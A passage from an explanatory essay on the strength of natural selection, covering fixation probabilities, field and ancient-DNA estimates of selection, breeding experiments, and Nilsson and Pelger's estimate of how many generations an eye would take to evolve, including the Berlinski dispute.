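In a large population the denominator is almost exactly 1 for any useful variant, so the formula gives Haldane's 2*s*. As *s* approaches zero, it gives 1/(2*N*), the same chance for every copy when the variant is neutral (has no effect on fitness). In a population of a million, a neutral mutation has one chance in two million and a mutation with a 1 percent advantage has one in 50. That is 40,000 times higher, even though selection this weak would be undetectable from year to year.

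When the effective population size differs from the actual one, *N*e replaces *N* in the exponents, but a new mutation still starts as one copy out of 2*N*. For organisms with a single copy of each gene, *fixation of new alleles* gives the same formula with 2 in place of 4. By that formula, the dark beetle, with *N* = 1,000, *N*e = 100 and *s* = 0.01, has about a 0.23 percent chance of fixation, only 2.3 times that of a neutral mutation.

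The beetle gains so little because its advantage is right at the limit of what selection can use, which is roughly

$$s > \frac{1}{N_e}$$

This condition compares how quickly drift and selection act. Drift takes on the order of *N*e generations to carry a variant from an intermediate frequency to fixation or loss, and selection takes on the order of 1/*s*. If 1/*s* is shorter, selection usually decides the outcome. This can happen even when drift changes the frequency more in any single generation, because the effect of selection grows in proportion to time, while the typical change due to drift grows only with the square root of time. If 10 percent of a population with an effective size of 10,000 carry a variant with a 1 percent advantage, drift typically moves the frequency by 0.3 percentage points in one generation and selection moves it by 0.09. After about 11 generations, the two effects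 are equal.

Whether selection can reliably favor an advantage of one in 10,000 depends on the population's effective size, *N*e. With an effective size of a million, 1/*N*e is one in a million. Kimura's formula gives the variant a 0.02 percent chance of fixation, 400 times the neutral chance, and gives an equally harmful variant practically none. With an effective size of 1,000, 1/*N*e is one in 1,000, ten times the variant's advantage. The helpful variant then has a 0.061 percent chance, the harmful one 0.041 percent and a neutral one 0.05 percent. (A single copy does better here than in the large population only because it has fewer other copies to replace.) Selection still shifts the odds, but too little to separate good mutations from bad ones reliably.

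Effective population sizes range from about 10⁴ to 10⁹ across living things, according to *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022), a textbook chapter. The smallest advantage that selection can use therefore ranges from about one in 10,000 in the smallest populations to one in a billion in the largest. This is the basis for the chapter's idea of a drift barrier, a limit on how far selection can refine a trait in a small population.

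Kimura also considered advantages that vary from generation to generation, as they would if dark shells helped in wet years and hurt in dry ones. Suppose a variant's average advantage is one tenth of the variance of that advantage, for example an average of 1 percent with a standard deviation of about 32 percent. A variant that has reached 1 percent of a very large population then has only about a 3 percent chance of fixation, whereas a constant 1 percent advantage would make fixation almost certain.

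### What a hundred fixations add up to

Suppose that 100 variants, each with a 1 percent advantage, reach fixation one after another. If their effects multiply, fitness rises by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, and after 1,000 fixations the factor is about 21,000. These factors measure fitness relative to the ancestors, not population growth. If the descendants could live alongside their ancestors after 100 fixations, they would leave about 2.7 offspring for every one the ancestors left.

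Fitness effects need not multiply. If each variant instead adds 1 percent of the original fitness, 100 of them only double it. New variants may also help less as a population becomes better suited to its surroundings. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* describes laboratory populations of the bacterium *E. coli* whose fitness kept rising over 60,000 generations, but at a declining rate.

At 2,763 generations each, 100 fixations, one after another, would take about 276,000 generations. Evolution can go faster if several variants spread at once. If each genome acquires beneficial mutations at a rate of *U*b per generation, then in organisms with one copy of each gene, these mutations reach fixation at a rate of about 2*N*e*U*b*s* per generation, which is the number that arise multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. The same chapter estimates that they spread one at a time only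 if *N*e*U*b is below about 0.01, or fewer than one beneficial mutation per 100 generations in a population of the effective size. Many real populations probably exceed this threshold.

Adaptation is not always faster when several mutations spread at once. In bacteria, which mostly pass on their genomes whole, two beneficial mutations in different cells compete, and one usually drives out the other. In the *E. coli* populations, some mutations rose to very high frequency and then vanished as fitter lines overtook them. Below the threshold, the rate of adaptation grows in proportion to population size, but above it, competition between mutations can slow this to growth with the logarithm of population size. Sexual reproduction reduces this competition by combining mutations from different parents in one offspring.

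### Genes that depend on each other

A gene's fitness is an average over the individuals that carry it, and they differ in their other genes. Read the Sequences uses this to explain why complex adaptations take so long to evolve. Suppose variant B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that also carry variant A. If 1 percent of the population carries A, and B is equally common in animals with and without A, one B carrier in 100 benefits. B's average advantage is then 0.05 percent, and its chance of fixation is about 0.1 percent. Once every animal carries A, B has its full 5 percent advantage and about a 10 percent chance of fixation.

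While A is rare, the advantage of B, which helps only alongside A, may also be too small for selection to outweigh genetic drift. Selection can outweigh drift for an advantage of 0.05 percent only when the effective population size is above about 2,000, but for an advantage of 5 percent, about 20 is enough. A therefore tends to spread first, because it is useful by itself, and B follows.

The essay describes complex adaptations as a series of such waits, about a thousand generations for A, another thousand for B, and so on. This overstates the delay, since B can start to spread before A is fixed. With a 1 percent advantage, A takes about 440 generations to rise from 10 to 90 percent frequency, and over that time B's average advantage rises from 0.5 to 4.5 percent. In organisms that pass on their genomes whole, a B mutation that arises in a carrier of A stays with A and has the full 5 percent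 advantage from the start. But few B mutations arise in carriers of A while A is rare, as with the mottled beetles.

### From one gene to a whole trait

Many traits, including body size, depend on a large number of genes. Animal and plant breeders predict how such a trait will change with the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2\, i\, \sigma$$

Here *R* is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next, *h*² is heritability, *i* is selection intensity and *σ* is the trait's standard deviation. This rule gives the shift of 0.04 standard deviations in the earlier example of darker beetles.

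To see what this means for a single gene, suppose that the number of offspring rises steadily with darkness. The example's selection intensity of 0.1 then means that a beetle one standard deviation darker than average leaves 10 percent more offspring. If a variant darkens its carriers by an amount *a*, its selection coefficient is

$$s = i\,\frac{a}{\sigma}$$

Now suppose that 1,000 genes affect darkness equally, each with a paler and a darker form that are equally common. The beetles still have one copy of each gene, but they now have two parents, so their genes mix. Each gene contributes *a*²/4 to the variance of the trait, and together the genes must account for 40 percent of that variance, the heritability in the example. So *a* is 0.04 standard deviations, and the darker form of each gene has an advantage of 0.04 × 10 percent, or 0.4 percent. With 10,000 genes, the advantage of each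 would be only about 0.13 percent, because selection on each gene weakens in proportion to the square root of the number of genes.

With 1,000 genes, one generation of selection raises the frequency of each gene's darker form from 50 to 50.1 percent. Those 1,000 changes add up to the shift of 0.04 standard deviations that the breeder's equation predicts. Barton notes that the rule for one gene extends to many in this way as long as their variants combine at random and their effects on fitness stay constant.

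After 100 generations, each darker form has reached a frequency of only about 60 percent, but the average beetle is about four standard deviations darker than at the start. It carries about 600 darker forms instead of 500. In the original population, the chance that a given beetle had 600 or more was one in several billion, which corresponds to about 33 bits of selection, so a modest population would have had no such beetle. Selection made such beetles ordinary by slightly raising the frequency of variants that were already common, while reproduction kept shuffling those variants into new combinations.

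Selection can change a trait even when it is barely strong enough to overcome drift at each gene. For an advantage of 0.4 percent, that threshold is an effective population size of 250. At that size, many individual genes would drift in the wrong direction. But across 1,000 genes, most of these random changes cancel out, while the small push from selection adds up. Over 100 generations, the average beetle would become more than three standard deviations darker, with chance adding or subtracting about 0.4 standard deviations.

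This response is limited because selection and drift gradually use up the variation that the population started with. Kimura cites a result by the geneticist Alan Robertson for organisms with two copies of each gene. When selection on each gene is weak compared with drift, the expected total response from existing variation is 2*N* times the response in the first generation, where *N* is the population size. A population of 100 that gains 0.04 standard deviations in the first generation would therefore gain about eight standard deviations in all, on average. Any further change has to come from new mutations, each of which starts as a single copy that chance will probably remove.

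## How strong is selection when biologists measure it?

The beetles' one percent advantage was an assumption, and real measurements vary enormously. Breeders and laboratory researchers record selection as it happens, field biologists follow wild populations for a few seasons, and others infer past selection from ancient DNA and fossils. Selection generally appears weaker when measured over longer periods.

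### Traits in wild populations

To measure selection on a trait, field biologists usually mark and measure wild animals or plants, then record which ones survive or breed. They divide each individual's success by the population average and fit a line relating this relative success to the trait, using a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983. The line's slope is the selection gradient. If the gradient for body size is 0.16, an animal one standard deviation larger than average leaves about 16 percent more offspring than average, provided its other measured traits are average. A simpler figure, the standardized selection differential, also called selection intensity, includes the effects of selection on related traits such as leg length.

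*The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 studies of 62 species, published between 1984 and 1997. Over 80 percent of the estimates concerned size and shape (morphology). Ignoring the direction of selection, the median selection gradient was 0.16 and the median selection differential was 0.13. Large values were rare. A companion analysis, *Strength and tempo of directional selection in the wild* (Hoekstra, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001), found that selection through survival was typically stronger when biologists measured it over days than over months or years.

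A differential of 0.13 changes the trait fairly quickly. With a heritability of 0.4, the breeder's equation predicts a shift of 0.05 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in about 20 generations. Selection on each gene variant behind the trait is much weaker. If 1,000 genes influence the trait equally, as in the beetle example, each favoured variant has an advantage of about half a percent.

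The published figures probably exaggerate selection. Most of the studies had fewer than 135 individuals and no replication. If a biologist follows 135 animals, half of which die, and size has no effect on survival, chance alone will still typically produce a gradient of about 0.06 in one direction or the other. Positive and negative errors can't cancel in an analysis that ignores direction. To be statistically significant by the usual standard, the gradient would have to be about 0.17, slightly more than the median that Kingsolver and colleagues found. Journals that prefer significant results will therefore publish more of the overestimates. Biologists also tend to study traits they already suspect are important.

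Selection on traits does not seem to be weaker in small populations. The meta-analysis *Are heritability and selection related to population size in nature?* found no relationship between population size and the magnitude of selection gradients.

### Single genes in the wild

Estimates of the selection coefficient *s* are newer than estimates for traits because geneticists needed molecular methods to relate most gene variants directly to survival. Thurman and Barrett (2016), in *The genetic consequences of selection in natural populations*, found more than 3,000 estimates of *s* in 79 studies. As with traits, most were small and a few were very large. The average was highest in studies that measured selection within a single generation. Thurman's blog post *(Genetic) Natural Selection in the Wild* (2016) adds that two field studies, one of a mustard plant and one of stick insects, supplied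 most of the estimates, and that many estimates were above 0.5. It also reports that only about 3.5 percent of the potentially relevant papers in their search had calculated a coefficient.

Most of the best-known cases are of relatively strong selection. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* compares its result with older ones for moths and snails, and *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* gives figures for malaria parasites.

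| Variant or form | Selection coefficient |
|---|---|
| Dark spittlebugs, declining as the climate warmed | 0.0125 to 0.0218 against |
| Dark-brown shells in a land snail | 0.061 against |
| Dark peppered moths, during their spread | 0.332 in favour |
| Dark peppered moths, during their decline (mean of 26 British sites) | 0.113 against |
| Drug resistance in malaria parasites | 0.1 to 0.7 in favour |

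The cavefish paper also cites averages of 0.11 in plants and 0.13 in animals for major advantageous variants. But the dark moths drew biologists' attention because they spread within decades, and nobody would notice a variant with an advantage of 0.1 percent. Field studies can show that strong selection on single genes occurs, but they almost never detect weak selection.

### Ancient human DNA

DNA from old bones lets biologists detect weaker selection because it covers hundreds of generations. The classic human case is lactase persistence. Most people stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, after childhood, but people with a genetic variant common in Europe keep producing it. The variant was rare or absent among the first European farmers and became common only in the Bronze and Iron Ages. In 2004 Todd Bersaglieri and colleagues used the DNA of living people to estimate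 its advantage at between 1.4 and 15 percent. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found strong selection until about 100 generations ago and a decline towards the present.

Biologists are still uncertain why the variant is an advantage. Segurel, Guarino-Vignon and colleagues (2020), in *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?*, studied Central Asian herders, who rely heavily on dairy products although most of them lack the variant. Drinking milk is evidently not enough to make the variant spread.

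Geneticists have also searched the whole genome for signs of selection, but migration changes how common variants are too. When farmers moved into Europe, any variant common among them became more common there, whether or not it was useful. According to *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations*, an apparent signal of selection on fat-processing genes in Native Americans was largely an artifact of this kind. Scans can also disagree. For the historical period, *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* recovered nine of the 12 candidates from a 2015 scan, but for the early Neolithic it recovered only one.

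The largest scan so far is from David Reich's laboratory at Harvard. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and neighbouring regions, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they predicted who carried it from how closely the people were related, then tested whether knowing when each person lived improved the prediction. A variant under steady selection should show a trend over time that ancestry can't explain.

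They found 479 independent places in the genome where they put the probability of directional selection (selection that pushes consistently one way) above 99 percent. The median coefficient was 0.86 percent, with a range of 0.43 to 4.3 percent. These coefficients are for two copies of a variant, so at the median one copy gives an advantage of roughly 0.43 percent per generation. At that rate a variant needs about 1,000 generations, or 30,000 years, to go from 10 to 90 percent of the population. One of the strongest cases, a variant that raises the risk of coeliac disease, rose from almost nothing to about 20 percent in 4,000 years. Selection was concentrated on variants linked to blood, immunity and inflammation, a pattern that Maravall-López, Truong and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*.

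Earlier work had found far fewer cases, and the 2024 study *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* raised the count only to 21, so the result depends heavily on the new method. The raw test statistics were inflated almost fivefold, so Akbari and colleagues could not use the standard threshold. Variants with higher scores were more often linked to some trait in living people, and they set the threshold at the score where this tendency levelled off. Simulations without directional selection did not produce the same pattern. Earlier scans had reported 38 places in the genome outside a dense cluster of immune genes, and 18 of them passed the new test.

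The New York Times (2026) reported that most experts accepted at least some of the 479 cases. Sasha Gusev, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, doubted the statistics and said that the findings "still require a leap of faith". Akbari and colleagues also estimated that more than 3,800 places were under selection, but Graham Coop of the University of California, Davis, thought the evidence for this larger set was weaker. Iain Mathieson, who led the 2015 scan, was less convinced by the claims about traits that depend on many genes. One such claim is that a combined score for the genetic variants associated with body fat today fell by about one standard deviation in 10,000 years, or 0.003 standard deviations per generation.

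Mathieson's own scan with Colbran and Terhorst covered 7,244 people in five regions and found only 31 signals, 24 of them in Europe. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because even in Europe their test would detect a 2 percent advantage only about half the time, and they thought it likely that many more variants had advantages below 1 percent. Akbari and colleagues could also miss weak selection, since their typical standard error is 0.17 percent. The median strength of selection among the variants they detected is therefore probably higher than among all variants under selection.

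Even if the larger scan is right, directional selection accounts for only about 2 percent of the changes in variant frequency that the scan measured. Drift and fluctuating selection account for the rest. Directional selection on human genes over this period therefore looks weak, both in the size of its coefficients and in its share of all change.

### Bacteria in flasks

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes the routine. Every day the researchers move 1 percent of each population to fresh growth medium, where it doubles about 6.6 times and returns to its previous size. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample, which they can later thaw to compete with the ancestor in the same flask.

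The populations became roughly 30 percent fitter than the ancestor in the first 2,000 generations and about 70 percent fitter by generation 50,000. Average fitness grew by about 0.013 percent per generation at first and 0.0006 percent afterwards. But the early mutations that took over were strongly favoured, typically giving an advantage of about 10 percent each. The average rose slowly because such mutations took many generations to appear and spread. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* points out that the usual measure overstates per-generation selection in bacteria by a factor of 1.44, which would reduce 10 percent to about 7.

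*The stagnation paradox* explains that the "70 percent fitter" figure comes from competition with the ancestor, and that a newer strain need not grow faster alone. The evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows separately.

Biologists had expected fitness to reach a ceiling in such a constant environment. Wiser and colleagues compared two curves that both slow down: one with an upper limit, and a power law, which has none. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that the power law fitted 50,000 generations of data much better, and that its fit held when the researchers added another 10,000. According to *FREQ-Seq2*, a population model produces the same curve if beneficial mutations compete with each other and each new one helps less in a fitter population.

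The populations had reached 73,500 generations when the pandemic forced the laboratory to freeze them. The experiment later resumed and moved to Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory in Texas in 2022. At about 2,400 generations a year, with no further interruptions, it would be at around 85,000 in late 2026.

### Selection by breeders

Breeders can apply much stronger selection than most wild populations experience, and they can keep selecting in the same direction. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins at the University of Illinois analysed 163 ears of one variety of maize. Their oil content averaged 4.7 percent and ranged from just under 4 to about 6 percent, while their protein content averaged 10.9 percent and ranged from about 8 to 14 percent. He and his successors bred separate lines for high and low oil and for high and low protein. For most of the experiment they kept about one ear in five in each line, a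 selection intensity of roughly 1.4 standard deviations. This is more than ten times the median that Kingsolver and colleagues found in the wild.

After 100 generations the high-oil line averaged about 20 percent oil and the high-protein line more than 25 percent protein. The average ear of the high-oil line had over three times as much oil as the oiliest ear of 1896. The range in the founding sample suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so the high-oil line's average had risen by more than 30 standard deviations. No amount of searching among the original plants would have found such an ear. The low-oil line fell below 1 percent, leaving hardly any oil to remove.

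When breeders reversed the direction of selection in parts of the lines after 48 generations, the plants responded, so the lines still had useful genetic variation. In 2004 Cathy Laurie and colleagues crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines from generation 70 to look for the genes behind the difference in oil. They found about 50 regions of the genome, each with a small effect, which together explained about half of the genetic variation.

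Chickens bred for meat changed even faster. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta (2014) raised three strains on the same feed: one that breeders had stopped selecting in 1957, one they had stopped selecting in 1978, and a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days the birds weighed on average 905, 1,808 and 4,202 grams. Because they ate the same feed, the difference comes from their genes, and it means that average weight rose about 3.2 percent a year for 48 years. Even if the standard deviation of weight in the 1957 strain was 15 percent of the average, which is a generous assumption, the average 2005 bird is more than 20 standard deviations heavier.

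But strong selection doesn't guarantee a response. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* describes fish that researchers selected for large or small size. The selection gradient in the large line was 1.39, nearly nine times the median in the wild. As the title indicates, size responded in only one of the two directions.

The breeding results show that small changes in each generation can add up to traits far outside the original population's range, with no sign that the total is limited to what the founders could produce. But the selection was strong, so the results do not show how far weak selection would have gone.

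### Fossil teeth

Estimates from fossils are at the opposite extreme. In 1976 Lande asked how much selection would be needed to explain the changes in the teeth of fossil mammals, including early horses. He assumed the kind of selection that requires the fewest deaths, in which only individuals beyond some cut-off die and the rest reproduce equally.

Suppose the average height of a tooth increases by five standard deviations in two million generations and its heritability is 0.5. The average rises by 0.0000025 standard deviations per generation, so by the breeder's equation the selection intensity must be 0.000005. This would happen if the only animals killed by selection were those whose teeth are more than about 4.75 standard deviations shorter than average, or roughly one animal in a million. Lande's result for the real teeth was about the same, one selective death per million individuals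 per generation.

No field biologist could detect selection this weak. But the fossils do not show that it happened, because Lande's figure is a minimum that assumes constant selection in one direction. Strong selection could also have made the teeth taller and shorter many times, leaving them only slightly taller in the end. The fossils do not rule out drift either. Over two million generations, drift alone would typically change tooth height by five standard deviations in a population with an effective size of 40,000.

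### Why strong selection produces so little change

If selection at the median strength in the wild had always pushed the same way, the tooth in this example would have changed by about 100,000 standard deviations instead of five over two million generations. Judging by ancient human DNA, change was much slower than field studies would predict even over a few hundred generations. Josef Uyeda and colleagues found the same pattern in 2011 when they combined more than 8,000 measurements of body size from field studies, fossils and comparisons between species. Populations often evolved rapidly over short periods, but the changes did not accumulate over periods of less than about a million years.

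One leading explanation is fluctuating selection, in which the favoured direction keeps changing. *Fluctuating selection* describes a ten-year study of a small freshwater crustacean. Selection on the timing of its dormancy varied from year to year, depending on how many of the crustaceans were eaten by fish. The average coefficient was 0.017, but the standard deviation was 0.097, so selection probably ran opposite to the average direction in about four years out of ten.

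Akbari and colleagues found reversals in human genes as well. A variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent. A study of either period alone would have found a selection coefficient of around 2 percent, though the net change over 9,000 years was small. They also argue that selection on the variants they detected cannot have been constant for tens of thousands of years, because many of them would then have spread to everyone in some populations but not in others, and geneticists find only a handful of such differences. They consider the alternative that selection became stronger with farming, crowding and new diseases. The anthropologist John Hawks favours this view and, in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, takes their scan as support for a model he had proposed almost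 twenty years earlier.

Fluctuation cannot be the whole explanation. In the crustaceans, the average selection of 0.017 would overtake the typical effect of the random swings after about 33 generations, so little net change over a million years requires an average very close to zero. Some of the measured fluctuation may also be sampling error. Michael Morrissey and Jarrod Hadfield argued in 2012 that this accounts for much of the apparent variation between years in field studies, and that directional selection is fairly consistent once it is removed.

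Stabilizing selection, which favours intermediate values of a trait, would keep the average near zero. A population at the best value for its surroundings will stay there, and if the best value shifts a little with the weather, biologists will measure directional selection in most years even though the population never moves far. Colbran and colleagues found strong stabilizing selection on women's waist-to-hip ratio in all the populations they could test. But Kingsolver and colleagues found no evidence that stabilizing selection is more common than selection that favours both extremes, and their median estimate for either was small. Detecting stabilizing selection takes much larger samples than most field studies have, so their result is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems.

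Stabilizing selection can also be strong on a trait but barely detectable in the genes that affect it. Akbari and colleagues explain that when the best value of a trait shifts, directional selection moves the population towards the new value over about 100 generations. Stabilizing selection then acts on each variant in proportion to the square of its effect on the trait. A variant with a typical small effect therefore has a selection coefficient of only about 0.0001, and selection that weak takes 10,000 to 100,000 generations to remove or fix it.

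Some of the selection that biologists measure also has no effect on the next generation. Svensson (2023) emphasizes that selection is distinct from the evolutionary response to it. In a wild bird population, *The ‘algebra of evolution’* found that heavier birds survived better, with a gradient of 0.108. The gradient for the genetic part of body mass was −0.025, indistinguishable from zero, though the uncertainty was large enough that the two gradients might be equal. The likely reason for the difference is that well-fed birds are both heavier and more likely to survive, and being well fed is not inherited. In wild Atlantic salmon, *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* found a gradient of 0.23 for body size among 1,185 females. Body size is heritable in that population, yet the fish did not evolve to be larger.

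"Weak in each generation" is therefore a reasonable description of selection on most individual gene variants, and the ancient DNA is the best direct evidence for it. The phrase doesn't fit selection on whole traits in the wild, where selection of typical measured strength would transform a population within a few hundred generations if it lasted. It also doesn't fit the moths, the drug-resistant parasites, the bacteria that took over early in Lenski's flasks, or almost anything breeders do. The slow change in the fossil record is compatible with weak selection in a steady direction, strong selection that changed direction, and sometimes no selection at all.

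## How many generations would it take to evolve an eye?

Selection on a single trait can work quickly, but an eye has many parts that must fit together, and Darwin admitted that the idea that natural selection could form one seems absurd at first. He thought the difficulty would disappear if there were a series of gradations from a simple eye to a complex one, each useful to its owner. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994), two biologists at Lund University in Sweden, laid out a continuous series of this kind, from a flat patch of cells to an eye like a fish's. They measured how much change the series involves and calculated that weak selection would take just under 364,000 generations to produce it.

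### From a flat patch to a focused lens

The series begins with a circular patch of light-sensitive cells, with dark pigment around and behind it and a transparent protective layer over it. An animal with such a patch can tell day from night, but it can tell almost nothing about where the light comes from, because each cell receives light from every direction above the skin. Nilsson and Pelger assumed that selection always favours better spatial resolution, the ability to distinguish fine detail. Resolution improves when each cell takes in light from a narrower angle.

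If the patch sinks into a pit, the rim shades the cells. A cell at the centre of a flat patch receives light from 180 degrees. At the bottom of a pit half as deep as it is wide, it receives light from 90 degrees, and when the depth equals the width, from about 53. Even a very shallow pit narrows the angle slightly, so a pit doesn't need a minimum depth to be useful.

Once the pit is as deep as it is wide, narrowing the opening improves resolution more than further deepening does. In a cavity four times as deep as its opening is wide, each cell at the back takes in light from an angle of about 14 degrees. But halving the width of the opening cuts the light to a quarter, and in dim light the random arrival of photons (particles of light) then obscures detail. Below a certain width, a smaller opening no longer helps, and a pinhole eye can improve only by acquiring a lens.

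By this stage the protective layer has thickened to fill the cavity. In the model, part of this filling gradually acquires a higher refractive index, which means that it bends light more strongly. A lens too weak to focus an image may seem useless, but simple geometry shows otherwise. Light from a distant point passes through a bare hole and makes a spot on the retina as wide as the hole. If the hole has width *A*, the retina is at distance *P*, and a lens in the hole has focal length *f*, the spot's width is

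$$A\left(1 - \frac{P}{f}\right)$$

A lens with a focal length ten times the distance to the retina narrows the spot by 10 percent, and one with a focal length twice that distance halves the spot's width. Resolution improves as the lens strengthens, until the focal length equals the distance to the retina and the image is sharp.

In the last stages the lens changes from an ellipsoid to a sphere and moves to the retina's centre of curvature, while the rim of the old opening stretches into a flat iris. The refractive index at the centre of the lens rises to 1.52, near the upper limit for living tissue, and decreases towards the edge. The focal length of the finished lens is 2.55 times its radius, which is Matthiessen's ratio, the ideal for a lens of this kind. Fish lenses come close to it.

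Living animals have eyes that resemble most of these stages. Many flatworms have pit eyes, the nautilus (a shelled relative of the octopus) has pinhole eyes, and fish and squid have eyes with focused lenses. These animals are not one another's ancestors, but their eyes show that each type is useful to some animal.

### Counting the steps

Nilsson and Pelger measured the change in steps of 1 percent. A ruler that grows by 1 percent seventy times doubles in length, because each step is 1 percent of the new length. For the eye, they counted changes in the lengths of straight parts, the arc lengths of curved parts, and the height and width of solid parts. The seven stretches between their eight model eyes total 1,829 steps. The last column of the table uses about 199 generations per step, the rate that follows from their assumptions.

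| Main change | Steps of 1% | Generations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The flat patch sinks into a shallow pit | 176 | 35,000 |
| The pit deepens | 362 | 72,000 |
| The retina grows and the opening begins to narrow | 270 | 54,000 |
| The opening narrows to a pinhole | 225 | 45,000 |
| A weak lens forms | 192 | 38,000 |
| The lens strengthens and an iris forms | 308 | 61,000 |
| The lens becomes a sphere and comes into focus | 296 | 59,000 |
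| Total | 1,829 | 364,000 |

Compounding 1 percent 1,829 times gives a factor of 80,129,540. If all that change went into a single length, a one-millimetre structure would end up 80 kilometres long. The model spreads the change over many dimensions, some of which shrink, so the eye itself does not have to grow nearly that much.

To convert steps into generations, Nilsson and Pelger used the breeder's equation, writing the standard deviation as a fraction of the average:

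$$R = h^2\, i\, V m$$

Here *m* is the average size of the part that is changing, *V* is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), and *R* is the change in *m* per generation. They set heritability, *h*², at 0.5, selection intensity, *i*, at 0.01, and *V* at 0.01. The product is 0.00005, so the part changes by 0.005 percent in each generation. The number of generations, *n*, then follows from

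$$1.00005^{\,n} = 1.01^{1829} = 80{,}129{,}540$$

which gives *n* = 363,992. Small aquatic animals often have one generation a year, so this is also roughly the number of years.

Nilsson and Pelger deliberately chose low values. Their selection intensity, 0.01, is one thirteenth of the median that Kingsolver and colleagues found in wild populations. If selection worked only by killing the animals with the worst eyes, it would reach that intensity by killing about one in 300 per generation. Dawkins pointed out another cautious assumption in his 1994 review for *Nature* (quoted at length in *The evolution of the eye*, an article on a religious website). Nilsson and Pelger let only one part of the eye change at a time, although real eyes can change in several ways at once.

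Lowering the selection intensity from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the estimate to about 3.6 million generations, and using the median intensity from the wild lowers it to about 28,000. The same article cites V. J. Torley's estimate of 3,640 years, based on values he considered realistic. It calls that figure absurd and treats it as a reason to distrust the whole model. A better reading is that, under strong selection, something other than selection on the eye's shape would limit how fast the eye evolved, such as the supply of suitable mutations or the growth of the brain.

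Because *V* is 1 percent, each step equals one standard deviation, and the whole series covers 1,829 of them. The high-oil maize moved more than 30 standard deviations in 100 generations, about 60 times the model's rate. The assumed speed is therefore cautious, but no breeder has moved a trait anywhere near 1,829 standard deviations. The equation also assumes that new mutations keep the variation at 1 percent throughout. Drift would hardly matter, because in a population with an effective size of 1,000 it would typically shift a trait by about 13 standard deviations over the whole series.

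### What the estimate leaves out

Nilsson and Pelger started with working photoreceptor cells (cells that respond to light) and left out the nervous system. They acknowledged that eyes cannot evolve on their own, because a sharper image is of little use to an animal whose brain cannot analyse it or one that sits on the seabed filtering food from the water. Their estimate of 364,000 generations is therefore the time an eye would need if its shape and optics were the only limits. They did not claim that any real lineage evolved an eye in that time. They concluded that eyes can adapt quickly when a species changes its way of life, so a living animal with a simple eye probably has no need for a better one.

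The nautilus is a hard case for this view. It swims and has a large pinhole eye, and according to the model's geometry even a weak lens would sharpen its sight. Dawkins suggested that the nautilus is stuck on a low peak in the fitness landscape, but the biologist Jerry Coyne said in *Twelve days of evolution. #4* (2015) that he had some quibbles with this explanation. The nautilus may not need sharper vision, or the right mutations may never have arisen. The calculation cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it assumes both the need and the mutations.

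Oakley and Pankey (2008) described some of the chemistry that the model omits. They explained how gene duplication and co-option produced complex lenses and phototransduction, the chain of reactions that turns light into a nerve signal. In gene duplication, a spare copy of a gene can change while the original keeps doing its job. In co-option, an existing component takes on a new role. For example, the proteins in many animals' lenses also serve as enzymes or protect cells from stress elsewhere in the body. As with the digital organisms that evolved EQU, selection could build partly on components that already existed.

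### The dispute over the paper

Many accounts wrongly describe the paper as a computer simulation. It calculates how long selection would take to follow a path that Nilsson and Pelger chose, and it contains no population of individuals and no random mutations. Dawkins helped to spread the mistake in *River Out of Eden* (1995), where he described model eyes mutating at random on a computer screen. The mathematician David Berlinski, a critic of Darwinian theory, attacked both the paper and its admirers in *A Scientific Scandal* (2003), published in the magazine *Commentary*. He correctly pointed out the mistake, quoting an email in which Nilsson confirmed that the work "is not based on computer simulation of eye evolution". He also called the misdescription scientific fraud, though nothing in his essay shows that Dawkins knew it was wrong. Coyne was still describing the paper as based on a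 computer simulation in 2015.

The mistake doesn't affect the estimate, but Berlinski also objected to the estimate itself. He complained that the paper doesn't show the calculations behind its figure of 1,829 or explain how lengths, arcs and widths combine into a single measure of change. *Commentary* published a further exchange, Berlinski and Nilsson (2003), *A scientific scandal?*, and Berlinski's side of it appears in his essay anthology *The scientific pretensions of atheism*. By Berlinski's account, Nilsson replied that the paper's equation, its references on optics and its passage on measurement supply what is missing. Berlinski answered that the optical model in those references was designed for the compound eyes of insects and similar animals, and performs poorly even for some of those, including locusts.

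Six pages are too few for a reader to reconstruct the 1,829 steps, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. Berlinski himself observed that if each step gained half as much resolution, the eye would need twice as many steps. That would take about 728,000 generations, which is still a short time in the history of life.

He also pointed out that an eye has disadvantages and asked whether a slight gain in vision would justify rebuilding an animal's skull to make a socket. Nilsson and Pelger did not account for disadvantages, which may well have stopped the process in some lineages. But the skull is a weak example, because box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and no skull.

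Berlinski's main objection was the absence of random variation. He argued that if each step in the series is certain to follow the last, the theory is not Darwinian, and that if it is not certain, no population could complete the series in the time allowed. He illustrated this with the change from the word "at" to "do" by way of "ao". A person can do this in two steps, but he calculated that drawing letters at random would take 26 × 26, or 676, changes.

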